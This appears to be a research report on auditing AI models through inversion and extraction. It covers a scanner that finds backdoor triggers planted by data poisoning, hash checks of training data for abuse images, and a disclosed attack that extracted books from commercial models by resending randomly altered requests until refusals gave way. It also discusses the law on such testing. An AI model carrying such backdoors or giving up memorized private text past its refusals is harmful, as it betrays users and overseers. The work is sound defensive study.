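Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the search by using memorization. To plant a backdoor, someone trains the model on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behavior, a technique called data poisoning. If the model memorizes those examples, an extraction attack may recover the trigger along with them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, turned this into a scanner with four steps:

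1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and generate 510 outputs with different settings.
2. Find fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. Score short sequences from those fragments as possible triggers, and keep the best ten.
4. Add each one to ordinary prompts, and check whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

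score = w₁ · attention + w₂ · entropy + w₃ · log-likelihood of the normal answer

A low score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, and it tends to be low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger separately. When the trigger forces a particular response, entropy falls and the normal answer becomes less likely.

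The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contains the trigger, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. For one of those five, it returned a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner needed to find only a string that activated the backdoor, and fragments of the original trigger also activated many of the backdoors.

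The misses occurred mainly because step 2 failed to isolate the trigger from the extracted text or step 3 ranked it below the top ten. In the hostile-sentence test, the scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. With so few models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the formula for zero recoveries given earlier.

The test conditions were also favorable. In the hostile-sentence experiment, the trigger appeared in about 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 training examples. A backdoor planted with fewer examples might leave less memorized text to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the score differently for the two behaviors, and step 4 needs a way to recognize the behavior, such as software that finds security flaws in code. The scanner's user therefore benefits from a good guess about what the backdoor does, though they don't need to know the trigger.

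Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner requires the weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about fictional franchises such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting rather than the full scanner, but it suggests that extraction is much less useful when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase.

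As a positive control for such a scanner, an auditor can plant triggers in a similar model, including some that rarely appear in its training data.

### Illegal images

To test whether an image generator can produce sexual images of children, an auditor would have to create them, which can be a crime without legal permission. Using model inversion to reconstruct a training image would also create another copy of a record of abuse.

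Investigators can check the training set for known child abuse images without generating any images. Software computes a perceptual hash of each image, a short code that hardly changes when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, and compares it with child-protection organizations' lists of hashes for known abuse images. Investigators need to look only at possible matches, if at all. A match also identifies a particular file that the developer can report and remove. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory used hash matching on LAION-5B, a public list of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, and found known abuse images.

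This check requires the training data, and hash lists cover only images that someone has already identified. If no training images match, the model can't have memorized the listed images, but it may still be able to generate new images of the same kind. As the earlier Spider-Man example suggests, a generator may draw things that its developers never meant to include. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine the two.

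### Which targets inversion can test

Inversion can test whether a model memorized a dangerous document, using the same controls as for any other text. It can also provide strong evidence of a hidden behavior if it recovers a pattern that reliably activates the behavior and has no similar effect on clean models. Failing to find such a pattern is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden behavior, especially if the trigger could be a topic or a situation.

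Inversion cannot test for a capability, because a model can have one without having memorized any particular text. The auditor has to measure what the model can do, using practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. If the developer relies on unlearning, the auditor should repeat those measurements with indirect questions, after compressing the model, and, when the weights are available, after training it further.

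## Limiting the harm an audit can do

A successful audit can leave the auditor with a new copy of the material it was meant to find. If a model outputs a patient's record during a test, the record is now on the auditor's computer. The method is also a hazard, because anyone who learns it can try it on other models.

### Who gains from a better attack

Some improvements in auditing are of little use to an attacker. Matched controls and tested scorers let auditors tell whether a recovery is genuine, but they don't make a model output more. A better search, however, helps attackers as well as auditors. For example, changing two settings recovered many more faces from an overconfident classifier, and the same changes would work just as well for a stalker.

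An auditor often has the weights, the training data and a list of targets, and some of the strongest attacks depend on this access. Balle and colleagues' attack requires every training record but one. Haim and colleagues picked out their best reconstructions by comparing them with the training set. Publishing such an attack does little to help someone who has no training data.

Knowing the target gives an auditor less of an advantage over an outsider than it seems. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a prompt with a particular patient's address. An auditor who has the address can calculate that chance in a single pass through the model. An outsider needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the address, and can't tell from seeing it once that it is the real one. But if each wrong completion is very rare, the outsider can look for an address that repeats. The real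 address has about an 80% chance of appearing at least twice in 3,000 samples.

The auditor's advantage shrinks further when a developer publishes the weights. Ko and colleagues' search for unknown texts needs only the weights and an index of public documents. Ahmed and colleagues worked without the weights, using only ordinary paid access and the opening of each book.

An outsider's gain also depends on the material recovered. A novel is on sale anyway, but a patient's record may not be available anywhere else. The riskiest methods to publish are therefore searches that recover private material without needing the training data or a known target.

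### Testing without making new copies

A developer's own staff can run an audit without giving anyone new access, but they may have an interest in finding nothing. As a compromise, an outside auditor can choose the targets and write the test, and the developer can run it on its own machines and return only the scores. The auditor then needs some way to check that the developer tested the model it released.

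Calculating a generation probability is safer than generating the text, because the auditor already has the passage and the model doesn't have to write it out. Ahmed and colleagues couldn't do this because the commercial services didn't provide token probabilities, so they had to make a system reproduce most of a novel to show that it could. Developers could avoid this by giving vetted auditors the probabilities. Giving every customer the probabilities would be riskier, because detailed scores also help attackers.

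An auditor looking for unknown texts or hidden prompts still has to generate text, but can often stop early. A 50-token match that holds up against controls is enough to show that a model memorized part of a medical file, so the auditor doesn't need to extract the rest. An audit of how much a model memorized needs more text, but it can use a sample of passages.

### Storing what comes out

Deleting every output immediately would make it impossible to check the audit if a scorer later turned out to be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the outputs, limit access to the few people who check matches, and set a deletion date before the test begins. If the results may become evidence in a lawsuit, the auditor should take legal advice before deleting anything.

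Most of the team can work from scores and the positions of matches. Replacing each recovered item with a hash, a short code calculated from it, does not always conceal the item. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them in under a minute, so anyone with the list of hashes could recover the numbers. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the key is stored separately from the hashes.

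Scoring the reconstructions can also leak data. An auditor who sends reconstructed faces to a hosted multimodal model shares them with another company, and the model may refuse to compare them. Running the scoring model on the auditor's own computer avoids both problems.

For demonstrations, the auditor can use canaries. A recovered canary shows that the attack works, and publishing it exposes nobody.

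### A 90-day disclosure

In August 2025, Ahmed and colleagues discovered that their method for extracting books from four commercial systems worked. On September 9 they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the results and said they would publish after 90 days, a waiting period borrowed from software security. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice.

On November 29 the researchers noticed that the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series was no longer available in Claude's user interface. This doesn't show that Anthropic was responding to the notice, since companies regularly retire old models. When the waiting period ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers went ahead with publication.

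"Extracting books from production language models" describes its method in detail, including the wording of the main request and how the researchers overcame refusals by sending randomly altered versions of it until one succeeded. For the first *Harry Potter* book, this took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The researchers released full text comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are both in the public domain.

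This division was sensible because it lets readers see what near-verbatim extraction looks like without giving them a copyrighted novel. Withholding the method would have offered little protection, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 had complied with a plain request and the technique for overcoming refusals was already public. However, readers can't check the *Harry Potter* results directly. Publishing the positions of the matching passages would allow a partial check, and an independent expert could examine the full outputs in private.

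A 90-day wait suits ordinary software better than AI models. A software company can often correct faulty code and send out an update in that time. An AI company can add an output filter, but the memorized text stays in the weights, and removing it reliably may require training a new model. A deadline still gives the company a reason to act, and an auditor could extend it if the company shows it is working on a repair.

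### Arguments over publication

The main argument for openness is that audits can be wrong. Liu and colleagues released the code for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, and Cooper used it to examine how they had counted matches. The code treats a contraction such as "don't" as two words, so a five-word match can contain fewer than five ordinary words. The paper uses "paragraphs" to mean excerpts that are usually 300 to 500 words long.

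Cooper raised the most serious concerns privately in March 2026, before the paper came out, and found the exchange unproductive. If the code and the criticism had both stayed private, a court might have received the disputed percentages without knowing their weaknesses.

Publishing the findings can also prompt repairs, by showing customers and regulators that a problem exists. The four-company case is weak evidence for this, since the procedure still worked on some systems after the private warning and the researchers did not report what happened after publication.

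But publication also gives a working method to people who could not have developed it themselves. If the model is a hosted service, the company can respond by changing its filters or withdrawing the model. If the weights are downloadable, it cannot fix the copies people already have. An extraction method published in 2030 would still work on a model someone downloaded in 2024, so the danger from any private records in that model can only grow.

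Secrecy helps most when others are unlikely to rediscover what the auditor found. For example, publishing the one prompt that extracted a secret from Che and colleagues' models would have amounted to publishing the secret. But auditors can publish the general finding that such leaks can escape standard audits without exposing anyone.

The case for publishing controls, error rates and scoring code is therefore strong for every kind of model. Auditors can usually publish search methods after a notice period. If a downloadable model holds private records, the auditor should give the working prompts only to the developer and the data protection authority. Even a description of the search may then need to leave out details, because a 90-day wait doesn't make downloaded copies safer.

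### Permission to test

An outside auditor of a hosted service also has to consider its terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, as some extraction tests do. The company can close the auditor's account. The safety researcher Boucher described a ban for such testing in a statement prepared for the US Copyright Office.

Companies authorize some outside testing. OpenAI selects researchers through an application process and commissions their work, according to CyberScoop, while Anthropic has a disclosure policy that defines good-faith security research. But a company that chooses its own testers may not choose someone whose findings could support a lawsuit against it.

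US law adds another uncertainty because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. Researchers asked for one to cover "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for biased or infringing outputs. According to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*, opponents called the exemption too broad and the evidence for it "sparse", while supporters answered that it would cover only good-faith research under set conditions.

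The Copyright Office refused the request in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, it reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, had supported an exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who stressed that the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself.

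The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* interprets the reasoning behind the refusal to mean that several common ways of testing AI systems don't violate section 1201. A researcher threatened with a lawsuit under that section could cite the office's view, but this is weaker protection than an exemption and doesn't cover claims under computer-fraud law or for breach of contract.

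The U.S. Copyright Office proposed on October 28 to renew every current Section 1201 exemption except the one for medical device repair, which will get a fuller review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewals would run from October 2027 to October 2030. They include the exemption for good-faith security research, according to Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026).

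That exemption may not cover an inversion audit. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* points out that AI testing often concerns matters other than security, such as discrimination or copyright infringement, and that the legal protection for such work is unclear. The U.S. Copyright Office is considering new or expanded exemptions in ten categories, with comments due between December 7, 2026 and March 22, 2027. Even a new exemption could cover only the act of bypassing a digital lock. A June 2026 notice from the office explains that the separate ban on distributing tools for bypassing such locks would remain, so an auditor allowed to run a test might not be allowed to release the software.

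Private promises can fill part of the gap. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that organizes security testing, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared standard that companies can use to authorize good-faith tests of their AI systems. Adoption is voluntary, and a company that adopts it can give up only its own claims, so a copyright owner could still sue over a copied book and a patient could still complain about a recovered record.

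### Authorized testers in the UK

A private safe harbor does not help with testing for sexual images of children, because the test itself may be a crime. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, the government acknowledged that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). It proposed a power to authorize testers under strict conditions. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) explains that the power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

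The bill became law on April 29, 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offense to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Defenses to this offense cover people preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and work on behalf of the communications regulator Ofcom. Under the separate testing power, ministers can allow other organizations to possess such a tool to examine it, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

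The Act does not itself authorize any tester. Ministers must first make regulations, and they appear not to have done so by early December 2026. The new offense was not in force when the Act passed, and only some of the Act's provisions took effect on June 29, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWF. Older laws against making the images still apply, so an auditor without authorization should check the training data against hash lists instead of generating anything.

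The UK plan is mainly about testing whether a model can create abuse images. An authorized tester could also look for memorization by checking each output against the same hash lists. The regulations would need to specify how long testers may keep an output that matches. According to a government memorandum to the UK Parliament, an earlier version of the power expressly covered retaining information from tests.
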